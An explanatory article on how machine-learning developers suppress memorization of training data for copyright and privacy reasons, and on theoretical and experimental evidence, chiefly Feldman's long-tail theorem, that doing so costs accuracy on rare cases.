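# Suppressing memorization in AI models and what it costs on rare cases

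## What memorization is and where it can be suppressed

Machine-learning models memorize part of their training data. A language model, which learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, can reproduce some passages from it word for word. An image classifier, which learns to put a label such as "lobster" on a photograph, may label an odd photograph correctly only because it was in the training set. Developers try to suppress memorization, either by reducing it or by at least keeping it from showing in the model's output.

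Suppressing memorization may reduce accuracy on rare cases. Some cases appear only once or a few times in training, and a model may be able to get them right only by memorizing them. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) proved that when data contains many such cases, a learner that does not memorize them falls short of the best achievable accuracy.

### Why developers suppress memorization

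Copyright is the most visible reason to suppress memorization. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. Most challenge the use of protected works for training, but a growing number concern outputs that match a protected work. Since November 2025, courts have also had to decide whether the model itself contains a copy, and they disagree. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copyrighted song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion contained no copy of the pictures it was trained on. The Munich judges inferred this from ChatGPT's output, and a simple request for the chorus of a song was enough to convince them (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). The Munich case is pending at the city's Higher Regional Court, according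 to the law firm Hogan Lovells' page *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

The other reason is privacy. Training text scraped from the web contains names, phone numbers and email addresses. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes several attacks that extract such details from a model.

### Label memorization

The word memorization has several meanings, and the most exact of them comes from Feldman. A model has memorized the label of a training example if it gets that example right only because the example was in its training data. Feldman measures this by comparing training with the example and training without it:

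mem = Pr[correct when trained with the example] − Pr[correct when trained without it]

These are probabilities because training involves chance, so the same data can yield somewhat different models. Suppose a researcher trains a hundred models on a dataset that includes a photograph of a lobster half hidden by seaweed, and 95 of them label it correctly. The researcher then trains another hundred on the same data without that photograph, and only 20 get it right. The photograph's score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. For an ordinary picture of a lobster, the two figures might be 99 and 98, which gives a score of 0.01, because the models can learn to label it from the other lobsters in the data. The first hundred models alone would not show this difference, since nearly all of them label both photographs correctly. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized if its score is above some fixed value,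 such as 0.5.

Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, distinguish memorization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data at the expense of new data. People often equate the two, but the paper points out that memorizing certain examples can improve accuracy on new ones, and that the usual measure of overfitting is an average, which cannot identify the examples a model has memorized. Comparing models trained with and without an example also works for text that has no labels. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model predicts a string better when its training data includes that string than when only that string is left out.

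### Reciting, recalling and working out

Three abilities of language models are easy to confuse, but suppression may affect them quite differently. Suppose the text of a leaflet for a medicine, drug A, occurs once in the training data. The leaflet warns that patients on drug A must not take drug B, because the combination causes dangerous bleeding.

A model shows verbatim memorization if it can continue the leaflet word for word from its opening lines. It shows fact recall if, using only its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), it can correctly answer whether a patient on drug A may take drug B, however the user words the question. A model may recall this fact without being able to reproduce a single sentence of the leaflet.

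The model may also reach the answer through a general rule. Its training data may include the facts that drug A blocks a liver enzyme and that the same enzyme breaks down drug B. A model can work out from these that drug B will build up in the blood, even if the leaflet was never in the data. But if the bleeding has no known mechanism, the warning is an arbitrary fact that no general rule predicts, like a person's birthday. The with-and-without comparison separates these cases, because a model retrained without the leaflet will still give the answer if the enzyme explains the bleeding but not if the warning is arbitrary.

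*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes between memorization, comprehension and reasoning, and notes that models can pass many tests of reasoning using only the first two.

There is experimental evidence that memorizing a text almost perfectly does not guarantee usable knowledge of what is in it. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated documents about invented events, trained language models on them, diluted with ordinary web text, and then asked multiple-choice questions about the events. Models trained on short, structured fact sheets soon predicted those sheets almost perfectly, yet improved least on the questions. Models trained on news articles, blog posts and other varied documents about the same events improved more. However, there were few fact sheets, so training repeated them far more often. Scores also rose on questions about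 events left out of training, so some of the gain must have come from picking up the style of the material.

Verbatim memorization is hard to measure because a short match may be coincidence. The usual minimum is a match of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 37 words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows why with an experiment on the model OLMo 2 32B. The model was given the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and of 5,000 comparable passages written too late to be in it. With endings of 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly, but the false-positive rate estimated from the later passages was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was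 just predictable text. With endings of 50 tokens, the two rates were 0.74% and about 0.04%.

### The long tail

Rare cases matter because there are many kinds of them, and together they make up a large share of the data. These cases are called the long tail. Feldman's example is pictures of birds, which include numerous species seen from different angles and in different surroundings. Similarly, a small fraction of the facts in web text occur very often and most occur rarely, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026).

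A standard description of such data is the Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of a kind is proportional to one divided by its rank, so the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 kinds and a training set of 50,000 examples. The set would contain about 4,400 examples of the most common kind, 44 of the hundredth and, on average, fewer than one of the ten-thousandth. Kinds expected to appear less than once in the training set make up roughly a fifth of all cases, so they will keep appearing when the model is used.

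A case or fact that appears exactly once in the training data is a singleton. In Feldman's example, about 17% of the training set (some 8,500 examples) are singletons. The leaflet is also a singleton if no other document mentions the interaction.

It is unclear how often models memorize rare text word for word. Xiong and colleagues cite work in which verbatim memorization rose steeply with the number of copies of a text, and models seldom memorized text with few copies. Badhe and colleagues cite other work for the claim that rare examples are the most vulnerable to verbatim leakage. If the first finding is more accurate, a measure aimed only at recitation will mostly affect widely copied passages, and any harm to rare knowledge will be a side effect.

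### Where suppression acts

Developers can intervene at four points: the training procedure, the training objective, the finished weights and the output.

The training procedure includes the choice of data and the way each example changes the weights. One way to suppress memorization at this stage is to remove duplicate texts, which doesn't affect the leaflet because there is only one copy. Another is differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one training example barely changes the trained model. This limits what the model can learn from any one text, including texts that appear only once. For the leaflet, it limits learning of the warning as much as the wording.

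The training objective is the score that training is designed to improve. For a language model, this score normally depends on how well the model predicts every token, but a developer can leave some tokens out. Whether this harms the model depends on which tokens the developer omits. The model doesn't need the leaflet's exact phrasing, but if the omitted tokens include the name of drug B, it may not learn the warning.

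After training, a developer can alter a model's weights to remove memorized text. Xiong and colleagues describe an experiment in which removing fewer than 0.5% of a model's neurons, the small computing units in its network, reduced its accuracy on memorized text by 60%. They add that the neurons involved in one memorized passage often contribute to others, so removing neurons to erase one passage can damage the others.

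The last point at which memorization can be suppressed is the output, where a rule can check text during generation and block any continuation that matches the training data. Only this kind of suppression leaves stored knowledge in place, so a model that cannot print the leaflet's sentence can still give the warning in other words.

Some methods are borderline cases. El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, add a layer just before a language model chooses its next token, and train only that layer. It compresses the signal passing through it, with the aim of losing exact wording while keeping general meaning. The original weights do not change, so whatever they stored is still there. But the layer acts on everything the model produces, so in principle it could remove a rare fact along with the wording. El Zein and colleagues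 report that book passages became much harder to extract while scores on general benchmarks stayed competitive, but these results do not establish whether the model lost rare facts.

A model can memorize a good deal of text that never reaches a user. Using a later book by the same author as a baseline, Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book could be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The gap may matter in court. Lemley and Cooper expect judges to find a copy inside a model only where the work is straightforward to extract. On that view, blocking the output might be enough to avoid such a finding, but it would not be enough if the law looks to the weights themselves.

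### What a fair test needs

Tests of suppression need to measure accuracy on rare cases separately, because an average can hide a large loss there. Suppose that 5% of test questions concern rare cases, and that suppression cuts a model's accuracy on them from 60% to 20% while accuracy on the rest stays at 90%. Overall accuracy falls only from 88.5% to 86.5%, and a gain of about two points on the common questions would cancel out this drop. Badhe and colleagues give a medical example, in which a system with high overall accuracy on medical images consistently misses a rare but aggressive type of cancer.

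Perplexity, which measures a language model's average uncertainty about the next token in a text, hides even more. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Formally, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to each correct token. Suppose the name of drug B is one token in a text of 1,000, and suppression cuts the probability of that name from 50% to 0.5%. The model is now very unlikely to give the warning, yet its perplexity rises only from 10 to about 10.05. Training itself also pushes models away from rare words, as Badhe and colleagues explain, because a model can often lower its average error by predicting a likely generic word instead of the rare correct one.

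So a fair test reports accuracy by rarity, with enough rare cases to measure it. Badhe and colleagues find that standard benchmarks lean heavily towards common knowledge. Researchers who separate out rare cases define rarity differently. *RPDR* (2026) places a question in the long tail if its subject appears in the data less often than a set threshold. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) uses word frequency, and reports that performance declines sharply from frequent words to rare ones. Neither count measures importance, since a drug interaction that rarely appears on the web may be basic knowledge to a hospital pharmacist.

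The rare group also has to exclude errors. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticize researchers for often lumping atypical examples together with errors. A lobster against a cluttered background is atypical, but a crab labelled "lobster" is an error, and a model loses nothing by failing to memorize it.

A fair comparison also holds the amount of suppression equal. One method might cut verbatim extraction by half and lower accuracy on rare cases by one point, while another cuts extraction by 95% and lowers accuracy by four points. Those figures do not show which method does less harm to accuracy for the same suppression, because the first might lower it by ten points if it also cut extraction by 95%. Researchers have to adjust both methods until they allow the same rate of extraction, on the same passages and with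 the same prompts, before comparing accuracy on rare cases.

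## Feldman's proof that rare cases must be memorized

Feldman's proof gives a reason to expect any method of suppressing memorization to lower a model's accuracy on rare cases, provided that the data meets certain conditions. A better method might therefore reduce the loss of accuracy but not eliminate it. Real data only partly meets those conditions, which limits how far the proof applies.

### The model

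Feldman's model is a simplified classification problem. The data is a mixture of N subpopulations, such as lobsters on a plate or lobsters half hidden by seaweed, and all members of a subpopulation have the same label. In the basic version the members are also identical, so the same case can appear more than once. A learner, which can be any training algorithm, receives n labelled examples drawn at random from the mixture. It then labels new cases from the same mixture, and its error is the share it gets wrong.

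The learner lacks two pieces of information. The first is how common each subpopulation is. Feldman starts from a list of possible frequencies, called the prior, which might contain a few high values and many low ones. He assigns each subpopulation a frequency picked at random from this list, then scales the frequencies so that they add up to one. Even a learner that has the whole list can't tell from it which subpopulation received which frequency.

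The learner also doesn't know the labels of subpopulations missing from its training data. In the most important case, the labels of the other subpopulations don't help it guess them. If there are ten equally likely labels, any learner will guess a missing subpopulation's label correctly only 10% of the time.

If the training labels are all correct, a learner does best by giving every case from the training set the label it had there and guessing the labels of all other cases. Feldman's theorem quantifies how much accuracy a learner loses by doing anything else.

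### Why a learner cannot skip the outliers

Memorizing the label of a singleton helps only if its subpopulation appears again. A subpopulation with a frequency near 1/n appears about once in every n new cases, so memorizing its label lowers the error by about 1/n. Outliers come from subpopulations so much rarer that they will practically never appear again, so memorizing their labels is useless.

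Feldman illustrates the problem with a mixture of only two frequencies. Half of the data comes from 500 subpopulations that each have a frequency of one in a thousand, and the other half comes from 500,000 outliers with a frequency of one in a million each. In a training set of 1,000 examples, about 184 of the subpopulations and about 500 of the outliers will appear exactly once, on average. Nothing in the data distinguishes these subpopulations from these outliers, because they have all appeared the same number of times and the labels are unrelated to the frequencies.

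Suppose there are two possible labels, and a learner ignores all 684 singletons and guesses on new cases from their subpopulations. It will get about half of those cases wrong. The 184 useful subpopulations make up 18.4% of new cases, so the error rises by about 9.2 percentage points. To avoid this, the learner has to memorize all 684 labels, including the 500 useless ones from outliers. If it had the true frequencies, it could skip the outliers, and the error would rise by only about 0.025 points.

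This conflicts with the older view that a learner should avoid fitting outliers. Standard theory limits how complex a model may become to fit its training data, and Feldman shows that a learner following the theory's usual bounds would memorize no singletons. These bounds don't use the prior, so they must hold even if every singleton is an outlier.

### The theorem

For singletons, the theorem is:

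error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

The full version has similar terms for cases that appear twice, three times and so on. The factor τ₁ (tau-one) is the cost of getting one singleton wrong:

τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is the average over the frequencies that the prior allows. In the denominator, α is the chance that one draw hits the subpopulation, and (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other n − 1 draws all miss it. Multiplying their product by n gives the chance that the subpopulation appears exactly once, but the n cancels in the ratio. The numerator has an extra α for the chance that the next case also comes from that subpopulation. The ratio is therefore the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. In the two-frequency example, it is (184 × 0.001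 + 500 × 0.000001) / 684, or about 0.00027, which is 0.27/n.

Because the frequencies are independent of the labels, the expected error is a sum over subpopulations. Each contributes the probability that the learner gets it wrong, multiplied by its expected frequency given the training data. For a singleton that expected frequency is τ₁, so every singleton the learner gets wrong adds τ₁ to the error. Getting a singleton wrong doesn't reduce the error on any other subpopulation. No learner can do better than the best guess on subpopulations that are missing from the data, and the error from those guesses is the lowest achievable error. The proof applies to every learner, regardless of its computing power.

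The size of τ₁ depends on how much of the data comes from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n. If every subpopulation is either much more common or much rarer than that, there may still be many singletons, but nearly all of them will be outliers. Feldman shows that a learner can then avoid memorizing any singletons with a negligible loss of accuracy. The result therefore requires many rare cases that are also likely to appear again.

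### The Zipf example

The Zipf distribution contains many such cases. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, Feldman calculates that τ₁ is about 0.47/n. The rarest subpopulation has a frequency of about 0.09/n, so an average singleton comes from a subpopulation about five times as frequent.

About 17% of the training set, or 8,500 examples, are singletons. If there are ten equally likely labels and a learner guesses on all the singletons, it will get about 90% of them, or 7,650, wrong. Multiplying by 0.47/50,000 gives about 0.07, so the error rises by roughly 7 percentage points. The lowest achievable error is about 15%, all of it from subpopulations that are missing from the training data. A learner that memorizes no singletons would have an error of about 22%.

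With two labels instead of ten, guessing is right half the time. The added error is then 4 points, and the lowest achievable error is 8.5%. In both cases, failing to memorize the singletons increases the error by almost half.

The theorem is about fitting examples, meaning getting them right after training on them. An example's memorization score is how much training on it raises the model's chance of getting it right. If a model would get an example right 10% of the time without training on it, it needs a score of 0.9 to get it right every time. Capping the score at 0.5 would limit it to being right at most 60% of the time. But if the model can work out the label from the rest of the data, it can fit the example with a score near zero. The theorem therefore requires memorization only for singletons whose labels a learner cannot work out this way.

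### Noisy labels

Some training labels are wrong, and memorizing a wrong label doesn't help. But a learner often can't tell which labels are wrong. If a crab labelled "lobster" is the only example of its subpopulation, that label may still be the learner's best guess.

Feldman accounts for this with a margin, which is the probability that the observed label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. Not fitting a singleton then raises the expected error by τ₁ times the margin. Suppose there are ten possible labels, and 20% of examples have their label replaced with one chosen at random. Some replacements will be right by chance, so an observed label is correct 82% of the time and each alternative is correct 2% of the time. The margin is 0.80, and in the Zipf example the increase in expected error per unfitted singleton falls from 0.47/n to about 0.38/n. Memorizing singletons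 is therefore still worthwhile, even though some of the memorized labels are wrong.

When a subpopulation has many examples and one is mislabeled, a learner can ignore the wrong label because the correct ones outnumber it. Memorizing the wrong label may do harm.

### From labels to whole examples

Feldman's theorem requires a model to retain only about three bits about each example when there are ten possible labels. But a model can apply a label to new members of a subpopulation only if it can recognize them, which can require retaining far more information. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved this in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* They constructed tasks in which any learner close to the best achievable accuracy must retain a constant fraction of all the information in its training data, which is on the order of nd bits for n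 examples of d bits each.

In one task, every example is a string of bits from one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the bits at a small number of positions, perhaps a few hundred out of 10,000, and the remaining bits of each example are random. The model has to assign new strings to the right cluster. If a cluster has only one training example, the model can't tell which positions are fixed. A new member will match that example at all the fixed positions and at about half of the others, so the model has to compare the two over a large part of their length. If it stored only a small part of each example, one of the many wrong clusters would too often match better by chance. The model therefore has to store thousands of random bits that have nothing to do with the cluster.

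The other task is a simplified version of language modeling. Each subpopulation has its own hidden string of random bits. Each example is a noisy copy of the beginning of that string, cut off at a random point, and the learner must predict the next bit. Because the cut can fall anywhere, the learner may need any bit of a singleton. To approach the best achievable accuracy, it has to retain almost everything about its singletons, including the noise.

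To separate such details from general knowledge, Brown and colleagues imagine an observer who already has a complete description of the mixture. They count only what this observer could still learn from the model about the particular examples in its training set, which excludes the general patterns the observer already knows.

The proof does not establish that anyone could extract this information from a real model, so Brown and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers, including neural networks, on artificial data from the cluster task. Using only the classifiers' outputs, they recovered on average more than 97% of the singletons' bits. They point out that the examples a learner must retain in these tasks are also the most likely to be sensitive, because each is the only one of its kind.

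### How the requirement falls with more data

The bound from Brown and colleagues counts only clusters with a single training example. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out what happens when a cluster has several. They reduced the problem to deciding whether a new point belongs to a certain cluster or to the background.

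In the main case, each point consists of d numbers, and the members of the cluster scatter around an unknown center. The cluster barely differs from the background on any single number, but slight differences across thousands of numbers add up, so one example is enough to answer the question with an error of 1%. Even so, any learner that does clearly better than guessing must retain on the order of d/n bits about its n examples, beyond what it has learned about the cluster itself. For points of 10,000 numbers, this is roughly 10,000 bits for one example and 1,000 for ten, ignoring constant factors.

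The proof relies on members of the cluster resembling each other only faintly, so most of what a model retains about its training examples is irrelevant to any new member. A result from information theory, the strong data processing inequality, limits the relevant fraction to about n/d. An accurate answer requires at least roughly one bit of relevant information, so the model must retain about d/n bits in total. More examples reduce this total because the model can average out their individual peculiarities.

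The requirement falls at different rates in different problems. In a version with bits instead of numbers, it again falls as d/n at first, but drops almost to zero once there are more than about √d × log d examples, which is around 900 for 10,000 bits, ignoring constants. With that many examples, a majority vote at each position recovers the center of the cluster, and the model no longer needs any individual example. In the cluster task from Brown and colleagues, the requirement falls much faster, by a factor of four with each additional example. This is because each new example exposes about half of the remaining irrelevant positions, and the positions left are more informative, so the model can also store a smaller share of them.

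In all three problems, Feldman and colleagues found simple algorithms that memorize close to the minimum, so there is little room to improve the bounds. For the main case, they conclude that only more data can reduce memorization while keeping accuracy. In a mixture of many clusters, those with the fewest examples contribute the most to total memorization. If language data behaves similarly, memorization could be suppressed with almost no loss of accuracy on topics that the training data covers hundreds of times, but not on those it covers once or twice.

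They also argue that the results are relevant to language models. A language model is a classifier that picks the next token, and its internal representation tends to place contexts with similar meanings close together, so contexts form clusters, many with only a few examples. The analogy is plausible, but the theorems are about much simpler data.

### Combining memorized features

In Feldman's theorem, memorizing an example helps only on new cases from the same subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) argue in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that this may understate the benefit, because a model may also be able to combine what it has memorized from different examples.

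Their theory covers linear models, in which each case contains a few features and the correct answer is the sum of the features' contributions. Some features are so rare that they occur in only one training example. The examples that contain only common features determine what those features contribute. If another example has one rare feature, subtracting the common contributions leaves the contribution of the rare one. The model can therefore learn a rare feature from a single example, but it has to fit that example exactly. It can then handle new cases that combine several rare features, even if that combination never appeared in training. When the training answers are noisy, the error grows with the noise and with the number of rare features in the case.

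This works because most training examples contain at most one rare feature. The guarantees for long-tailed data assume that frequencies fall off faster than in a Zipf distribution, and in the researchers' simulations the errors rose when frequencies followed the Zipf rate. The result therefore doesn't directly extend Feldman's example, which uses a Zipf distribution.

Zhou and colleagues also tested neural networks on adding three handwritten digits. They assigned the values 0 to 9 to ten unfamiliar characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and put each in exactly one training example. Each test case contained two of these characters. Three of the networks processed each image separately before combining the results. Without restraint on memorization, their test loss (a measure of error) was between 0.14 and 0.18. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that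 discourages memorization, raised it to between 0.64 and 2.87, although the training loss stayed below 0.06. A fourth network, which mixed the three images from its first layer, had a test loss of about 23 with or without weight decay. So memorization helped only the networks whose design let them combine what they had memorized.

The test cases reused the same ten images, so the experiment shows that networks can combine memorized items but not that they can recognize new drawings of them. Strong weight decay also restricts everything else a network learns, which may cause some of the increase in loss.

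If language models combine rare facts in a similar way, suppression could do more harm than Feldman's theorem implies. Suppose a model has memorized from one leaflet that patients on drug A must not take drug B, and from another text that a certain cold remedy contains drug B. It could then warn a patient on drug A against the remedy, even if no training text mentions drug A and the remedy together. If suppression removed either fact, the model could not give this warning. But memorized errors would also carry over into such combinations, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that mislabeled examples can make combinations worse.

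### How far the argument reaches

None of these results shows that a language model must be able to recite its training data. In the leaflet example, the "label" is whether a patient on drug A may take drug B. Feldman's theorem gives a reason to memorize that answer, but not the leaflet's sentences. Feldman and colleagues say explicitly that memorizing labels does not in general require memorizing the examples. The tasks from Brown and colleagues do require a model to retain whole examples, but only internally, so a rule that blocks copied text at the output is compatible with their result.

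Fitting the training examples is also different from being accurate on new cases. Feldman points out that because real photographs seldom repeat exactly, one could alter any learner to give wrong answers on precisely its training examples with almost no effect on its accuracy elsewhere. The version of the theorem for realistic data rules this out by assuming that a learner's answer on a training example is coupled to its answers on the rest of the subpopulation. The weaker this coupling, the less accuracy the learner loses on new cases by not fitting its training examples. Feldman shows that the coupling can hold for methods that copy the label of the most similar training example, and for linear classifiers if the subpopulations are sufficiently distinct, and considers it likely for neural networks. The theorem would not apply to a measure that changes a model's behavior on the training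 text itself but not on related questions, because such a measure would remove the coupling.

For language, the most doubtful assumption is that rare cases share little structure with common ones. If a known enzyme explains why drugs A and B are dangerous together, a model can work out the warning without memorizing it. Suppose that in the Zipf example a learner could infer the labels of 80% of the singletons from the rest of the data. Only 1,700 would then need memorizing, and a learner that didn't memorize them would lose about 1.4 points instead of about 7. Better representations have this effect because they change which cases count as separate subpopulations. Brown and colleagues also treat subpopulations as independent, which they call a significant simplification for language and images. They expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it. A rule is useful only if training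 can find it. Feldman notes that some rules are too hard to compute, so a learner must memorize the cases they would have explained.

More data weakens the argument too, but less than one might expect. Feldman considers a problem with 5,000 subpopulations and ten labels, in which some intervention caps the memorization score at 0.5. With 10,000 training examples, the cap adds 3.5 points to a lowest achievable error of 11.3%. With 50,000 examples, it adds only 1.5 points, but the lowest achievable error is 1.8%, so the cap nearly doubles it. Larger datasets also tend to contain new kinds of cases. With 50,000 examples and 25,000 subpopulations, the cap adds 3.1 points.

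The theorem compares a learner with the best possible one. Real models fall short of the best possible learner for many reasons besides too little memorization, so suppressing memorization can improve a particular model without contradicting the theorem. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that penalizing memorization during training raised accuracy by 1.5 points on one image dataset and lowered it on another.

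Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, go further and argue that memorization is not necessary for good generalization. They study a class of problems for which earlier work proved that, on some data, an accurate model must reveal which examples it was trained on. Their method randomly compresses the trained model into far fewer dimensions and adds noise, after which it no longer reveals this. They prove that the compressed model has a comparable "generalization error", meaning the gap between its error on training data and its error on new data. A model can have a small gap and still do badly on both. They also explain that their result is consistent with the earlier one because the compressed model doesn't meet that result's conditions. It is also consistent with Feldman's theorem, which is about the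 error on new cases.

A more practical way around the theorem is to use information that is not in the training data. A learner has to memorize outliers only because the data doesn't show which singletons will matter later, and developers sometimes know this. If they can tell that nobody will have a legitimate reason to ask for a private phone number, they can remove it from the data without losing any accuracy that matters.

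## Image classifiers trained with less memorization

Feldman's theorem gives the loss of accuracy for an idealized learner, but calculating the loss for a real image classifier would require knowing the subpopulations in a large collection of photographs and their frequencies, which nobody does. Researchers have therefore looked for the loss experimentally, either by removing memorized images from the training data or by keeping every image and penalizing the network for memorizing. The experiments support the claim that memorization helps on rare images, but they also show that less memorization can raise average accuracy. They don't establish how much rare classes lose when average accuracy rises this way.

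### Measuring memorization with thousands of models

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, ran the first direct test of the theory. Retraining without each image in turn would take millions of training runs, even for a set of 50,000 images. They instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. Each image was therefore used to train about 70% of the models and left out for the rest, so the same models could be used to calculate a memorization score for every image.

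They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. For each photograph, they could compare about 1,400 models that had trained on it with about 600 that had not. They trained another 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small photographs in 100 classes. The scores measure what an image adds to 70% of the data. They are probably somewhat too high for a model trained on the full set, because a model with fewer similar images to learn from depends more on each one.

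About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Images with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabeled. On CIFAR-100, different network designs memorized largely the same images. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a similar pattern for vision transformers, a newer design. A small group of images was highly memorized, and most of the others had low scores.

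### Removing the memorized images

Feldman and Zhang removed the ImageNet images with memorization scores of at least 0.3 and trained new models on the rest. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when they removed the same number of randomly chosen images.

The difference of 0.8 points is about 400 of the 50,000 test images, which is small given that each removal took out about 410,000 training images, and it rests on only five training runs per setting. But the comparison understates the value of the memorized images in two ways. A random 32% of the data contains about a third of the memorized images, so removing it loses part of the same benefit. The memorized group also includes mislabeled images, and removing those should raise accuracy. Removing the memorized images still lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, the opposite of what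 would happen if they were mostly noise.

Even so, the 3.4-point loss doesn't measure the effect of suppressing memorization. Removing an image also prevents the model from learning general patterns from it, so some of the loss has nothing to do with memorization. And a model trained on the remaining images may memorize others instead. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) reported that removing the outliers most vulnerable to a privacy attack made previously safe examples vulnerable to the same attack.

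### Test images that depend on one training image

The theory also predicts, more specifically, that many test images will each be labeled correctly thanks to a single memorized image from the same rare subpopulation. To look for such pairs, Feldman and Zhang calculated the influence of each training image on each test image, which is how much more often models label the test image correctly if they have trained on that training image. They selected same-class pairs in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence on the test image of at least 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

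| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in these pairs | Share of test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |

Nearly nine in ten of the affected ImageNet test images depend on a single training image. Feldman argues that a learner can't distinguish these useful single examples from outliers. MNIST has few such pairs of training and test images because its digits vary little and each has thousands of examples.

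Feldman and Zhang then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which make up at most 2% of the data. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 affected test images, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Memorizing these training images therefore helped almost only on similar test images, as the theory predicts.

Part of this effect is an artifact of the datasets. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken together, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. A model in use will rarely be given a near-copy of a training photograph. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike but did not come from the same set of photographs. The method can also miss influential images. If two training images show the same rare view of a lobster, removing either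 one may change little, so neither counts as influential even though the model needs at least one of them.

But the effect on ImageNet is modest. If each of the 1,462 test images gained the minimum 15 points, overall accuracy would rise by 0.44 points, and their combined gain could not exceed 2.92 points. In Feldman's Zipf example with ten labels, memorizing the singletons added about 7 points. Feldman and Zhang expect techniques that limit memorization to disproportionately harm under-represented groups.

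### The same test on text

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated the removal test on three language tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, and which topic a question belongs to. To avoid training thousands of models, they estimated the memorization scores from a single trained model. For each example, they calculated how much the model's probability for the correct label would change if that example counted slightly less in training.

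On the film reviews, removing the most memorized 30% of the 6,920 training sentences lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for removing a random 30%. The difference is about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences. On the other two tasks, removing memorized examples also reduced performance more than removing random ones.

The memorized reviews were atypical. In the most memorized tenth of the negative reviews, an average of 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% in all negative reviews. In the sentence task, one of the most memorized examples required the model to treat a keyboard as a piano, and the two words appeared together only twice in the training data. Zheng and Jiang used a small pretrained model and retrained only its last few layers, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

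### Penalizing memorization during training

Becker and colleagues kept all the training data and suppressed memorization itself. They labeled each training image with a random number that stayed the same throughout training. For ImageNet there were 100,000 possible numbers, so about 13 images shared each one. They then added an extra output, called a head, to the network and trained the head to predict each image's number from the network's final internal representation of the image.

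The number is unrelated to what the picture shows, so the head can predict it only if the representation contains details specific to that image. With an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet, the head predicted about 70% of the numbers correctly, while guessing would be right once in 100,000 tries.

To suppress memorization, Becker and colleagues penalized the rest of the network whenever the head predicted the correct number. The penalty depends on log(1 − p), where p is the probability the head assigns to that number, so it grows steeply as p approaches 1. A factor λ (lambda) sets its strength. Training therefore improves the head's predictions while also removing the details that make them possible from the representation.

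On ImageNet, a vision transformer reached its highest test accuracy, 68.5%, with the penalty strength λ set to 10,000. That was 1.5 points higher than without the penalty, although accuracy on the training images fell. On CIFAR-100, even weak penalties lowered the test accuracy of a different network, and a vision transformer also did worse with the penalty. Whether the penalty helps therefore seems to depend more on the data than on the network's design.

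ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, while CIFAR-100 has 500. This difference is relevant because when Becker and colleagues trained on smaller portions of ImageNet, the penalty improved accuracy only if the portion was large. They suggest that with many images, the features shared by images of a class are mostly typical of that class, but with few images they may be coincidences. For example, if most of the lobsters in a small training set happen to lie on blue plates, a network that can't use the details of individual images may rely on the plates to recognize lobsters. Near-duplicate images also explain part of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100, since the penalty reduced accuracy less on a version without them.

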